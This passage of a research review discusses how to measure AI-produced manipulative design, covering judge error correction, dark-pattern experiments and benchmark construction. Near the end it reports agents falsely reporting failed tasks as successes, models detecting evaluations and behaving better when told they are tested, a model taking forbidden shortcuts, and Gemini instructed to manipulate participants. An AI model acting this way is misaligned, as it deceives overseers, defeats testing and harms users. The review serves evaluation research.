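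Clearer instructions may not bring judges' scores closer to those of human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges score news summaries, medical conversations and casual dialogue. They identified the parts of the instructions on which the judges disagreed most, and a language model rewrote those parts without seeing any human labels. For the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. For the other two kinds of text, neither measure met the researchers' preset standard for improvement.

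Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen parts raised agreement among the judges much less, but left them slightly closer to the humans on all three datasets, though this difference could be chance. So a team that revises its codebook until the judges agree may be moving them toward an interpretation that people don't share. The team would need to check each revision against human labels to find out.

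### Subtler wording is harder to detect

Benchmarks of text detection have a related problem, because the manipulation that is easiest to collect is also the easiest to spot. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, started with persuasive news passages, diplomats' social media posts and online debates, all written by people. Four language models paraphrased these texts, rewrote them to make the persuasion subtler or more overt, or wrote new persuasive texts on the same subjects. Four models, used as detectors, then had to distinguish the persuasive texts from ordinary ones.

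In English, the detectors' F1 scores were on average 10% higher for the newly written texts than for the human ones, 5% higher for the more overt versions and 20% lower for the subtler versions. On the news passages, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for human texts, 0.90 for newly written ones and 0.40 for subtle ones. Plain paraphrasing barely changed the scores, so the drop probably comes from the subtlety and not from a machine having written the text. The same pattern appeared in five other languages.

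Half of the texts were persuasive, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.67. No detector did noticeably better than that on the human-written debates. Modzelewski and colleagues tested for persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. A detector of manipulation would also have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion.

*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject of manipulation, with 401 pairs of harmful and safe answers in seven categories of harm. The annotators' kappa on a sample was 0.68. Six models detected physical harm best, with an average accuracy of 84.3%, and harm to the user's autonomy worst, at 71.4%. Asif and colleagues suggest that this is because violations of autonomy are subtle and depend on context. But the autonomy category has only 56 examples, so the 3.8-point gap between it and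 economic harm (75.2%) amounts to about two examples.

The test also doesn't measure specificity, the share of safe answers correctly classified as safe, because the models classified only the harmful answers. A model that labeled every text unsafe would have made no errors on that question. The dataset's safe answers would make specificity easy to measure.

### Correcting a judge's rate

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct its total even though they can't tell which labels are wrong. The judge's flags consist of the true cases that it catches and the clean texts that it flags by mistake:

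observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 48% of answers as manipulative, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The estimated share of answers that are actually manipulative is (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.75, or about 37%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would catch about 355 of the 373 manipulative ones and wrongly flag about 125 of the 627 clean ones, for a total of 480 flags.

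These numbers are close to GPT-4o's in DarkBench. The next table applies the formula to all three judges, using specificities calculated from the same published agreement figures as the human rates above.

| Judge | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 37% |

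The correction reduces the difference between the judges' rates from 16 points to about one. It works well here because the humans labelled a sample of the same models' answers to the same kinds of prompt. So about 36% is a better estimate of DarkBench's average than 48%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. For the judge in the example, this threshold is 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%, so the judge overestimates the rate for any model that manipulates in fewer than 80% of its answers.

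Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The size of the human-labelled sample matters most, because judge labels are cheap. If every label is independent, DarkBench's 1,680 human labels give the 37% a margin of error of about 3 points either way. With 200 labels, the margin would be 6 to 7 points, too wide to separate most of the models in DarkBench.

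### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are no better than chance. The closer this divisor is to 0, the more the formula magnifies any error in the other figures. For GPT-4o on sneaking, it is only about 0.42. The corrected rates for sneaking are roughly 50% for Claude and Gemini but 60% for GPT-4o, mainly because GPT-4o flagged slightly more of the full set than of the human-labelled sample.

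The formula can also give a negative rate when a pattern is rare. For example, a judge with a specificity of 0.80 should flag at least 20% of the texts even if none are manipulative, but it might happen to flag only 15%.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that if a judge flags nothing, no reweighting can recover the true rate from the observed rate of zero. A judge with low sensitivity can also miss most cases even when it flags some. If it catches one case in five and never raises a false alarm, an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%.

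A comparison of models fails most seriously when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two models each manipulate in 40% of their texts, the first bluntly and the second subtly. The judge has a specificity of 0.90 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

| | Blunt model | Subtle model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
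| Observed rate | 44% | 30% | 14 points |
| Corrected with the average sensitivity | 50% | 30% | 21 points |

Correcting every model's score with the same error rates makes the comparison worse when the judge's errors differ between models, because the correction treats that difference as a difference between the models themselves. Modzelewski and colleagues' results suggest that such differences are likely, since detectors miss more of the subtle texts. A benchmark that used this correction could therefore reward a model for hiding its manipulation better.

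*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which language models judged answers to biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened the estimated gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09), but it did better on Qwen's (0.38).

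Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method, PPI++, correctly put Gemma ahead. It bases the estimate for each model on the human labels and uses the judge only to refine that estimate, giving a weak judge little weight. But it put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, three times the true figure.

Fiedler recommends that researchers report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and weaken their claims if the judge is inaccurate or its errors differ between models. People therefore still have to label a sample of every model's output, at least until researchers have shown that the judge's errors are similar across models.

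*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is an example of partial compliance. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews were similar, and measured the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 human-labelled pairs. It then used these figures to correct the rates for 65,704 pairs, with intervals that include the uncertainty in both. But none of the 164 pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the study had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for such pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.

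## Does a high score mean that people are in fact manipulated?

A judge that matched human annotators perfectly would still only count manipulative techniques, not measure their effect on people. The cancellation dialog scored 3 for the size of its button, and would score 3 whether the button stopped half of the shop's customers from cancelling or none of them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show some people the dialog and others a plain version, and compare how many in each group cancel.

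Akbulut and colleagues argue for measuring both process harm and outcome harm. In their view, manipulation does process harm even when it fails, but it does outcome harm only if it changes a person's belief or behaviour against that person's interests. Before a model's release, a developer can reliably observe only what the model does. The team therefore tested whether a model's use of manipulative techniques predicts effects on people. If it did, developers could count the techniques instead of running experiments to measure the effects.

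### More techniques, but not reliably more effect

The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US and India, and considered a question of public policy, finance or health. About a third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side and an instruction not to deceive. The rest talked to Gemini when it had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques.

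In the finance task, before and after the conversation, people divided a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then stake a bonus on their choice. In the policy task, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus. In the health task, they could give up bonus money to try a food supplement.

A language model judge checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was given the explicit instructions, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. Yet what people believed and did differed little between the two conditions.

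| Domain | Gemini compared with the cards | Explicit instructions compared with the covert goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures, but not more donations | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more existing beliefs; otherwise no significant difference |
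| Health | The explicit version reversed more beliefs; the covert goal alone strengthened fewer | Reversed more beliefs |

Frequent use of manipulative techniques therefore didn't reliably predict larger effects. This doesn't show that the techniques are harmless, because both versions of Gemini could also use honest arguments, and the measured changes include the effects of those arguments. If honest arguments caused most of the change, tripling the number of manipulative replies would add little. A version that argued for the same side without any manipulative techniques would make a better comparison.

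Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, while maligning others and casting doubt on the person's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. These correlations are exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests. Any causation may also run the other way, since Gemini may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The effects also don't generalize well across countries, as results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

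### Can a model predict belief change from the text?

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. GPT-4o had a hidden harmful aim in some conversations, such as making the user more dependent on AI, and a hidden benign aim or none in others. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges. Their ratings changed by an average of about 16 points in either direction.

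The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from existing methods for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the shift, and the ninth, a general persuasiveness score, had a correlation of 0.14. Noisy measurement can't explain such low figures. Even if random error made up half the variance in both the scores and the ratings, removing it would raise a correlation of 0.05 only to 0.10.

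Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each conversation and the person's first rating, then estimated the second. Without information about the person, their predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of that correlation may come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. GPT-4o, the best of the four, was off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everyone would have been off by about 16, and the other three models did no better than that or only slightly better, so forecasts like these can't yet replace experiments with people.

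*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) tested how 120 people responded to manipulative and neutral replies. Its vulnerability index, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.58 for appeals to authority, 0.53 for emotional urgency, 0.49 for social proof and 0.22 for neutral replies. The index combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so someone who became upset and refused to comply could still count as vulnerable.

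The statistics are also inconsistent. The paper gives the correlation between the intensity of manipulation and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. It reports an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.41, but the value calculated from its test statistic is 0.19. The study is weak evidence that framing matters, and its numbers are not usable as effect sizes.

### What experiments on interfaces have found

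The evidence that deceptive interfaces change behaviour is stronger. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) concludes that they do, though the size of the effect varies widely. Outside attempts to reduce the effects have mostly failed. Studies rarely find links between the effects and personal characteristics such as age, so the designs seem to work on nearly every group that researchers have tested.

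In one such experiment, which Strahilevitz presented to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), people were offered a data protection plan. 11% accepted under a neutral design, 26% under a mild deceptive design and 42% under an aggressive one. Counting everyone who dropped out as a refusal lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. The neutral group is essential because some people who accept an offer want it. Each deceptive condition combined several patterns, so the totals don't show which ones raised acceptance.

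Other studies measure the effect of a single pattern. On the ticket website StubHub, hiding the full price until checkout raised profits by more than 20%, according to *A Juridicidade e a Regulamentação dos Dark Patterns* (2023). In the test shop of *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021), sneaking led people to buy an extra product by accident in 38 of 134 cases.

In an experiment on cookie notices by Nouwens and colleagues, removing the button for refusing cookies raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. Blocking the page until the visitor answered did not change consent compared with an ordinary banner, according to a later paper also titled *Dark patterns in online shopping*.

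### Which designs do people fail to avoid?

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted nine types of deceptive design into 55 real shopping and service websites. Twenty-nine people and five computer-use agents, which operate a browser for a user, carried out tasks such as ordering a pizza. Twenty-five of the people believed the inserted designs belonged to the websites. The table gives the share of encounters in which people and agents avoided each design.

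| Type | People | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | 100% | 95–100% |
| Forced action | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake social proof | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up ad | 86% | 66–100% |
| Confirmshaming | 85% | 83–97% |
| Disguised ad | 60% | 45–84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselection | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

People resisted open pressure much better than designs they could overlook. Several said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex without reading them, which protects against a shaming message but not against a pre-ticked box.

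The result for false hierarchy gives reason to doubt that the cancellation dialog would manipulate people, since all its points were for that pattern. But the participants were young, frequent online shoppers with a task to finish, and they could easily refuse an offer they hadn't asked for. A customer who is unsure about cancelling may be easier to sway. The sample is also small. The published error margins imply only about 30 to 45 encounters with most types of pattern.

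These avoidance rates don't measure how much the designs changed people's behavior, because nobody did the same tasks on versions of the pages without them. Some of the 15% who didn't avoid confirmshaming may have wanted the offer. For hidden information, the researchers counted a failure whenever someone didn't open a link such as "See extra fee of the product". Many people may have missed the fee, but the test doesn't show how many would have changed their purchase if they had seen it.

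### Can agents stand in for people?

If agents fell for the same designs as people, researchers could test thousands of artifacts without recruiting anyone, and Guo and colleagues see some promise in this approach. In their study, people avoided 67.5% of the designs overall, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. No difference between people and an agent on a particular type of design was statistically significant, but the study had so few encounters that it could easily miss real differences. For example, people avoided preselection 44% of the time, and one of the agents avoided it only 13% of the time.

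Cuvin and colleagues found a much larger gap between agents and people. In their 600 generated tasks, deceptive designs steered six agents to the unwanted outcome in 59.6% to 78.5% of attempts, compared with 31% for 200 human participants. On 100 tasks from real websites, the figures were 55% to 71% for agents and 33% for people.

| Category (generated tasks) | People steered | Six agents steered |
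|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 55% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction | 44% | 86–100% |
| Forced action | 34% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection | 23% | 47–66% |
| Urgency | 23% | 50–88% |
| Social proof | 18% | 60–94% |

No person or agent reached the unwanted outcome on clean versions of the generated pages. This shows that they could do the tasks, but for some patterns the unwanted outcome may have been impossible on the clean page. For example, if the clean page doesn't add a vase to an order of flowers, nobody can buy the vase by mistake.

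The studies also differ on whether tests on agents can at least rank the designs by how well they work on people. In SusBench, the nine types rank in nearly the same order for GPT-5 as for people (rank correlation 0.83). Across Cuvin and colleagues' six categories, the correlation is −0.2, and social proof was the least effective category on people but among the most effective on GPT-5.

Differences between the tasks may explain this conflict. SusBench used social proof to promote extras that the agent had no reason to choose. Some of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, such as buying "the best Air Fryer", left the choice open, and an agent may treat a claim about popularity as useful evidence. The team also used an agent's results to make the generated designs harder, which may have made them unusually effective against agents.

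An agent's susceptibility also depends on its settings. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of attempts in which it was steered rose from 38% to 71%. A benchmark that used agents in place of people could therefore show a change in manipulation when only the agent had changed. For now, agents can help choose which designs to test on people, but can't measure how large the effects on people are.

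### Is an attempt enough?

Some people would say that the score shouldn't depend on whether manipulation works, because attempting it is wrong either way. This argument is convincing for lies. If a shop falsely warns that it will delete a customer's past orders, it has done something wrong even if the customer ignores the warning.

Scoring the design alone also avoids a practical problem with experiments. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) points out that experiment participants may share data freely because they expect the researchers to protect it. The study therefore measured how strongly each button stands out on real cookie banners instead of recording participants' clicks.

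The argument is weaker for designs that contain no falsehood. When a model makes a button large by default, there may be no attempt to manipulate, and so nothing of that kind to condemn. Definitions that don't require intent avoid this problem, but they require the design to impair or distort people's choices. Calling the dialog's button deceptive under such a definition is therefore a claim about its effect, and the label is wrong if the button changes nobody's decision.

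The opposing view is that labelling designs without measuring their effects penalises harmless persuasion and misses designs that influence people without being noticed. The experiments support part of this. Annotators in Chen and colleagues' audit gave more than a fifth of their labels to vivid button colours, but SusBench's participants were best at resisting visual emphasis. They were worst at finding hidden information, which annotators can also overlook.

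But a score based only on effects would be worse, because good arguments also change beliefs and a clearly displayed price changes what people buy. Small effects are also easy to miss. If a design raised acceptance of an unwanted plan from 11% to 13%, 20,000 more people per million visitors would accept it, yet an experiment would need about 4,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

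Labels alone are therefore enough to condemn false claims and unauthorized charges. For visual emphasis and emotional pressure, a high score shows only that a model often uses the technique, and showing that people are manipulated requires evidence about the technique itself.

| Pattern | Evidence from people | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs | Higher profits on a real ticket website | Measured effect |
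| No button to refuse cookies | Consent up by more than 20 points | Measured effect |
| Sneaking, obstruction | Extra purchases in a test shop (sneaking); 55% and 44% steered in Cuvin and colleagues' tasks | Measured effect |
| Countdown timers, low-stock messages | More purchases in an experiment by Koh and Seah, which Guo and colleagues cite | Measured effect |
| Preselection, trick wording | People failed to avoid them more than half the time, but SusBench had no clean version | Probable effect |
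| Forced action, social proof | 34% and 18% steered in Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, but only 8% and 9% not avoided in SusBench | Effect depends on the task |
| Confirmshaming | 15% not avoided, with no clean version | Mostly principle |
| False hierarchy | Avoided every time in SusBench | Mostly principle |
| Nagging | SusBench excluded it because it has no fixed interface structure | Principle |
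| Appeals to fear or guilt in conversation | Associated with less change in belief | Principle |

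## How should a benchmark of manipulative artifacts be built?

A benchmark has to score the designs themselves, because nobody can run an experiment on customers for every artifact. Its builders should first write down what they will claim the score shows. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers presented evidence of validity. People also disagree about how to define deceptive design, so a modest claim is easier to defend. The score could be the share of a model's artifacts that contain a pattern from a published codebook, for a fixed mix of tasks and a known way of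 prompting the model.

Suppose a team wants to compare ten models that build online shops.

### One brief, four requests

The team writes 200 briefs, 20 for each of ten processes such as memberships, free trials, refunds and checkout. Every model gets the same mix of briefs because the task can affect the results more than the model does, as it did in Chen and colleagues' audit.

Each brief includes a fact sheet with the shop's stock, prices, sale dates and renewal terms, so annotators can check claims such as "Only 2 left".

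The team then writes four versions of each brief that differ in only one sentence. The first three follow Chen and colleagues' prompt conditions, and the fourth resembles a request that Lin proposes.

| Request | Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | What the model does by default |
| Business-oriented | "The shop wants more members to stay." | Whether a commercial goal brings in deceptive designs that nobody requested |
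| User-oriented | "Members should find it easy to do what they came to do." | Whether a general concern for users keeps them out |
| Openly manipulative | "Make it as hard as possible for members to cancel." | Whether the model complies |

Lin's example prompts change both the goal and the screen, which goes from a subscription upgrade to a cancellation process. Any increase in deceptive designs might therefore come from the change of screen rather than the request to manipulate.

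In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used more tightly matched requests to study whether AI agents misrepresent their own work, for example by reporting a failed download as a success. They wrote 1,532 tasks in a neutral version and a version with an inducement, such as a deadline or a reward, and kept the facts, files and tools the same. In long tasks, xAI's Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of neutral runs and nearly 100% of induced ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 58% to 83%, so which model looks more honest depends on the version used.

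The team should therefore report a separate rate for each request. An average would mix what a model does by default with what it does on request, and would depend on how many manipulative requests the team chose to include.

Each request starts a new session, so that the model can't infer the purpose of the others from the openly manipulative one. The business version also gets a scripted follow-up asking for higher sales, because most of the deceptive designs in Krauß and colleagues' study appeared after such requests. The team scores the first answer and the final one separately.

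### What to score and what to record

A single component takes little work to score, but neither it nor a single page shows what happens after a user clicks the "Cancel" link. A repository contains all of an application's files, but repositories vary greatly in size, and larger ones have more places for a deceptive design. The team therefore asks for a small working application and scores one process within it, such as everything from joining to the end of a membership. This takes more work than scoring single screens, which may partly explain why fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

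The score also depends on whether the benchmark counts screens or whole processes. If each screen in a five-screen process had an independent 20% chance of containing a deceptive design, 67% of processes would contain at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Annotators should attach each label to a particular screen so that other researchers can calculate either rate.

The team keeps the source code to check whether a timer resets, and screenshots at a fixed window size to show how strongly a button stands out. An interaction trace logs every click, the screen that followed and any change in the shop's database. The team also extracts the text and notes where each sentence appeared, so that annotators can compare the claims with the fact sheet. Annotators don't see the model's own explanation of its design, since customers won't see it.

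### What software can check

When an artifact's code runs, some of its properties can be measured without anyone's judgement, such as whether cancelling a membership takes more steps than joining. A person or a browsing agent first has to find both routes, and a script then replays them so that anyone can repeat the count. Starting from the account page each time, the script counts the clicks and screens until the database lists the customer as a member, and then until the membership has ended. Form fields are better left out of the count, because joining requires a name and card number, which could make a needlessly long cancellation look short by comparison. The codebook still has to define how many extra steps are too many, since one confirmation click may protect customers from mistakes.

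To test a countdown, the script calculates when the offer ends by adding the time remaining to the current time. If the timer shows 15 minutes at 12:00, the offer ends at 12:15. The script then reloads the page at 12:05, when the timer should show 10 minutes. If it shows 15 again, it has reset and the end has moved to 12:20. The script repeats the test in a fresh browser profile, because a fake timer may store the time a visitor first arrived. Finally, it sets the clock past the deadline to check whether the price changes.

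Similar tests cover other patterns.

| Question | Test | Result that counts against the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Is the low-stock message real? | Change the stock in the database from 2 to 340 and reload | "Only 2 left" is still there |
| Are the defaults fair? | Open each form for the first time | A box for marketing or a paid extra is already ticked |
| Does checkout add anything? | Put one product in the basket and go to the last step | An extra item, or a fee that earlier pages didn't show |
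| Does cancelling stop the charges? | Cancel, then move the application's clock forward two months | The test payment system receives another charge |
| Can the customer leave? | Try the close button, the Escape key and the browser's Back button | None of them works |

No published audit of AI-generated interfaces seems to have run tests like these. The payment test would be especially useful because it reaches the back-end code that Krauß's and Chen's teams didn't examine.

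Scripts can also fail without any deceptive design, so the team first checks that customers can join. If they can't, the team records the application as broken. If they can join but can't cancel, the team counts that as deceptive design but marks it as a possible malfunction.

### Which labels still need people?

Software can measure a button, but people have to judge whether its size misleads anyone, whether a sentence shames the customer, whether a true message applies unfair pressure, and whether a demand for identification is excessive. Two annotators label each neutral artifact independently. They can answer "cannot tell" and can add a severity tier beside each label. They don't know which model or request produced the artifact, because an annotator who knew the request was openly manipulative might look harder for tricks.

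Ten models produce 2,000 neutral artifacts. If the two annotators each spent ten minutes on every artifact, they would need about 670 hours in total. A language model judge can label the other 6,000 first answers and the follow-ups, as long as people also label a random sample for each model and each request to measure the judge's errors.

### Matched pairs and natural cases

Matched pairs are a good way to find out what a judge responds to. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, used them to test whether misleading charts lead browsing agents to wrong decisions. Each of their 140 pairs keeps the instructions, page structure, available actions and hidden scoring the same and changes only the chart. An agent can choose the correct action, an irrelevant one, or the one the misleading chart suggests.

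On average, the 13 agents succeeded on 77% of the tasks with clean charts and 43% with misleading ones. In 689 cases, an agent solved the clean version of a task but failed the misleading one, and in 616 (89%) of these it chose the action the misleading chart suggested. So most of these failures came from the chart's particular trick rather than general confusion.

A benchmark could pair the cancellation dialog with a version in which "Cancel" and "Keep my benefits" are equally large and clear. A judge would pass the pair only if it flagged the first version and not the second. A judge that flagged every cancellation screen would find all the deceptive versions but pass none of the pairs. Other pairs could use the same screen but change the facts, so that "Only 2 left" is true in one case and false in the other. A judge that relied on urgent wording would fail these pairs because it would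 treat both versions the same.

Someone other than the builder should check each pair, because a redesign can introduce a second difference. For example, enlarging the "Cancel" link may push the list of benefits off the screen. In Li and colleagues' study, four researchers reviewed the charts, the task descriptions and the running pages.

Constructed pairs can't show how often a judge will be wrong on real output, because the tricks in them tend to be obvious and half of the artifacts are deceptive. Live websites, which Guo and colleagues used, are a more realistic setting, but the researchers still choose which designs to insert. The judge's error rates should therefore be measured on the random sample of the models' own output.

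### How many artifacts are enough?

If p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent artifacts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 artifacts and an observed rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. The model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 57%.

A comparison of two models is less certain because both rates vary. The margin for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 200 + 0.25 / 200), or about 10 points. Suppose five models score 42%, 46%, 50%, 54% and 58%. Only three of the ten possible pairs differ by more than 10 points. After a Bonferroni correction for the added risk of false positives from making ten comparisons, only the lowest and highest scores differ significantly. The evidence therefore doesn't support ranking the models from first to fifth. Two models with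 true rates of 48% and 52% would appear in the wrong order about one time in five.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, had a similar problem when they ranked 14 models on the quality of their interfaces. Average scores ranged only from 3.45 to 3.73 on a five-point scale, and the researchers warn against taking the exact order seriously. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which readers need to see such problems.

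Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many artifacts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 40%, the team would need about 390 artifacts per model. For a difference between 50% and 45%, it would need nearly 1,600.

Comparing the models brief by brief takes fewer briefs to reach the same precision. If two models' results were unrelated and both had rates of 50%, their labels would differ on about 100 of the 200 briefs. If both models tend to fail on the same briefs, the labels might differ on only 50, and the margin of error for the difference between their rates would fall from 10 percentage points to about 7.

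Writing new briefs adds more information than rerunning the same ones. If the 200 artifacts came from ten runs of each of 20 briefs, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same brief, they would carry as much information as about 54 independent artifacts (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the 7-point margin would grow to 13. Results for a single process are also imprecise. With only 20 briefs on free trials, the margin for one model is about 22 points.

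These margins hold only if every label is correct. Correcting for the errors of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 would widen the 7-point margin to about 9 points, even if the team knew both figures exactly.

### What to publish

For each pattern, the team should publish how well the annotators agreed before discussing their labels, along with the number of joint "yes", joint "no" and split answers. Bean and colleagues were right to report agreement on their own review, in which two reviewers read each of 46 papers. Their average kappa over 30 questions was 0.524, but an average doesn't show which questions had low agreement.

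Individual labels matter because different groups of people may disagree consistently. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate interfaces while playing users with different backgrounds. Simulated users with high and low technical literacy produced similar overall rankings, but they agreed less about how much control an interface gave them, and some models moved by up to six places between groups. Real users might not split the same way, but nobody can look for a split if the team publishes only majority labels.

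The team should also publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, as Fiedler recommends, and do the same for each request.

Finally, the team should report results under at least two codebooks. A broad one might count every countdown timer as manipulative, and a narrow one only false timers. If annotators record the facts separately ("there is a timer", "the deadline is real"), software can apply both codebooks without new labels. Suppose one model often adds accurate timers, while another hides fees. The first might score 50% under the broad codebook and 30% under the narrow one, while the second scores 46% and 40%, so which model looks worse would depend on whether accurate timers count.

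Such reversals already occur between benchmarks on the same subject. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) found that the top models on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom when they had to complete passages about the religion instead.

### Training on the test, suspicion and refusals

Once the benchmark is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. A model could learn the published briefs, or learn to keep the favoured button just under the size limit. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and testing for contamination. If the team held back another 100 briefs, it could compare each model's rates on the public and private sets. But the margin of error for that difference is about 12 points, so only a large effect would be visible. Private briefs also don't help against a model that has learned the codebook.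 Annotators should therefore have a category for manipulation that the codebook doesn't list, and the team should track whether it grows.

A model may also produce less manipulative designs if it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in the institute's pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. However, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to the results, while telling them what it measured changed the results substantially. The six models they studied also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so a test can understate a model's safety.

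The clearest case of better conduct comes from a small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In one test environment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The team can run the same check by writing some extra neutral briefs and adding a sentence about the benchmark's purpose to a random half of them. If a model's designs are much less manipulative with that sentence, its ordinary score may be too favourable whenever it infers the purpose without being told.

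Refusing an openly manipulative request is a good response, but a model that refuses a neutral one has built nothing to score. Suppose a model delivers 100 of the 200 neutral applications, and 50 of those are deceptive. Its deception rate is 25% of the briefs but 50% of the delivered applications. The team should publish both figures and count refusals and broken applications separately.

Li and colleagues' results show how a model can seem more robust to misleading charts because it also fails more often with clean ones. Misleading charts lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 16 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 31, but Haiku solved only 61% of the clean tasks, compared with 85% for Opus. Among the tasks that each model had solved with a clean chart, Haiku failed 43.5% with the misleading one and Opus failed 40.3%.

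Counting only delivered applications can also skew the results, because a model may refuse the briefs that most often lead to deceptive designs. When the team compares two models, it should also report their rates on the briefs that both completed. For the openly manipulative request, it should separate models that refuse from those that build an honest cancellation process instead. It should count a model as complying if it warns about the law but still builds the obstructive version.
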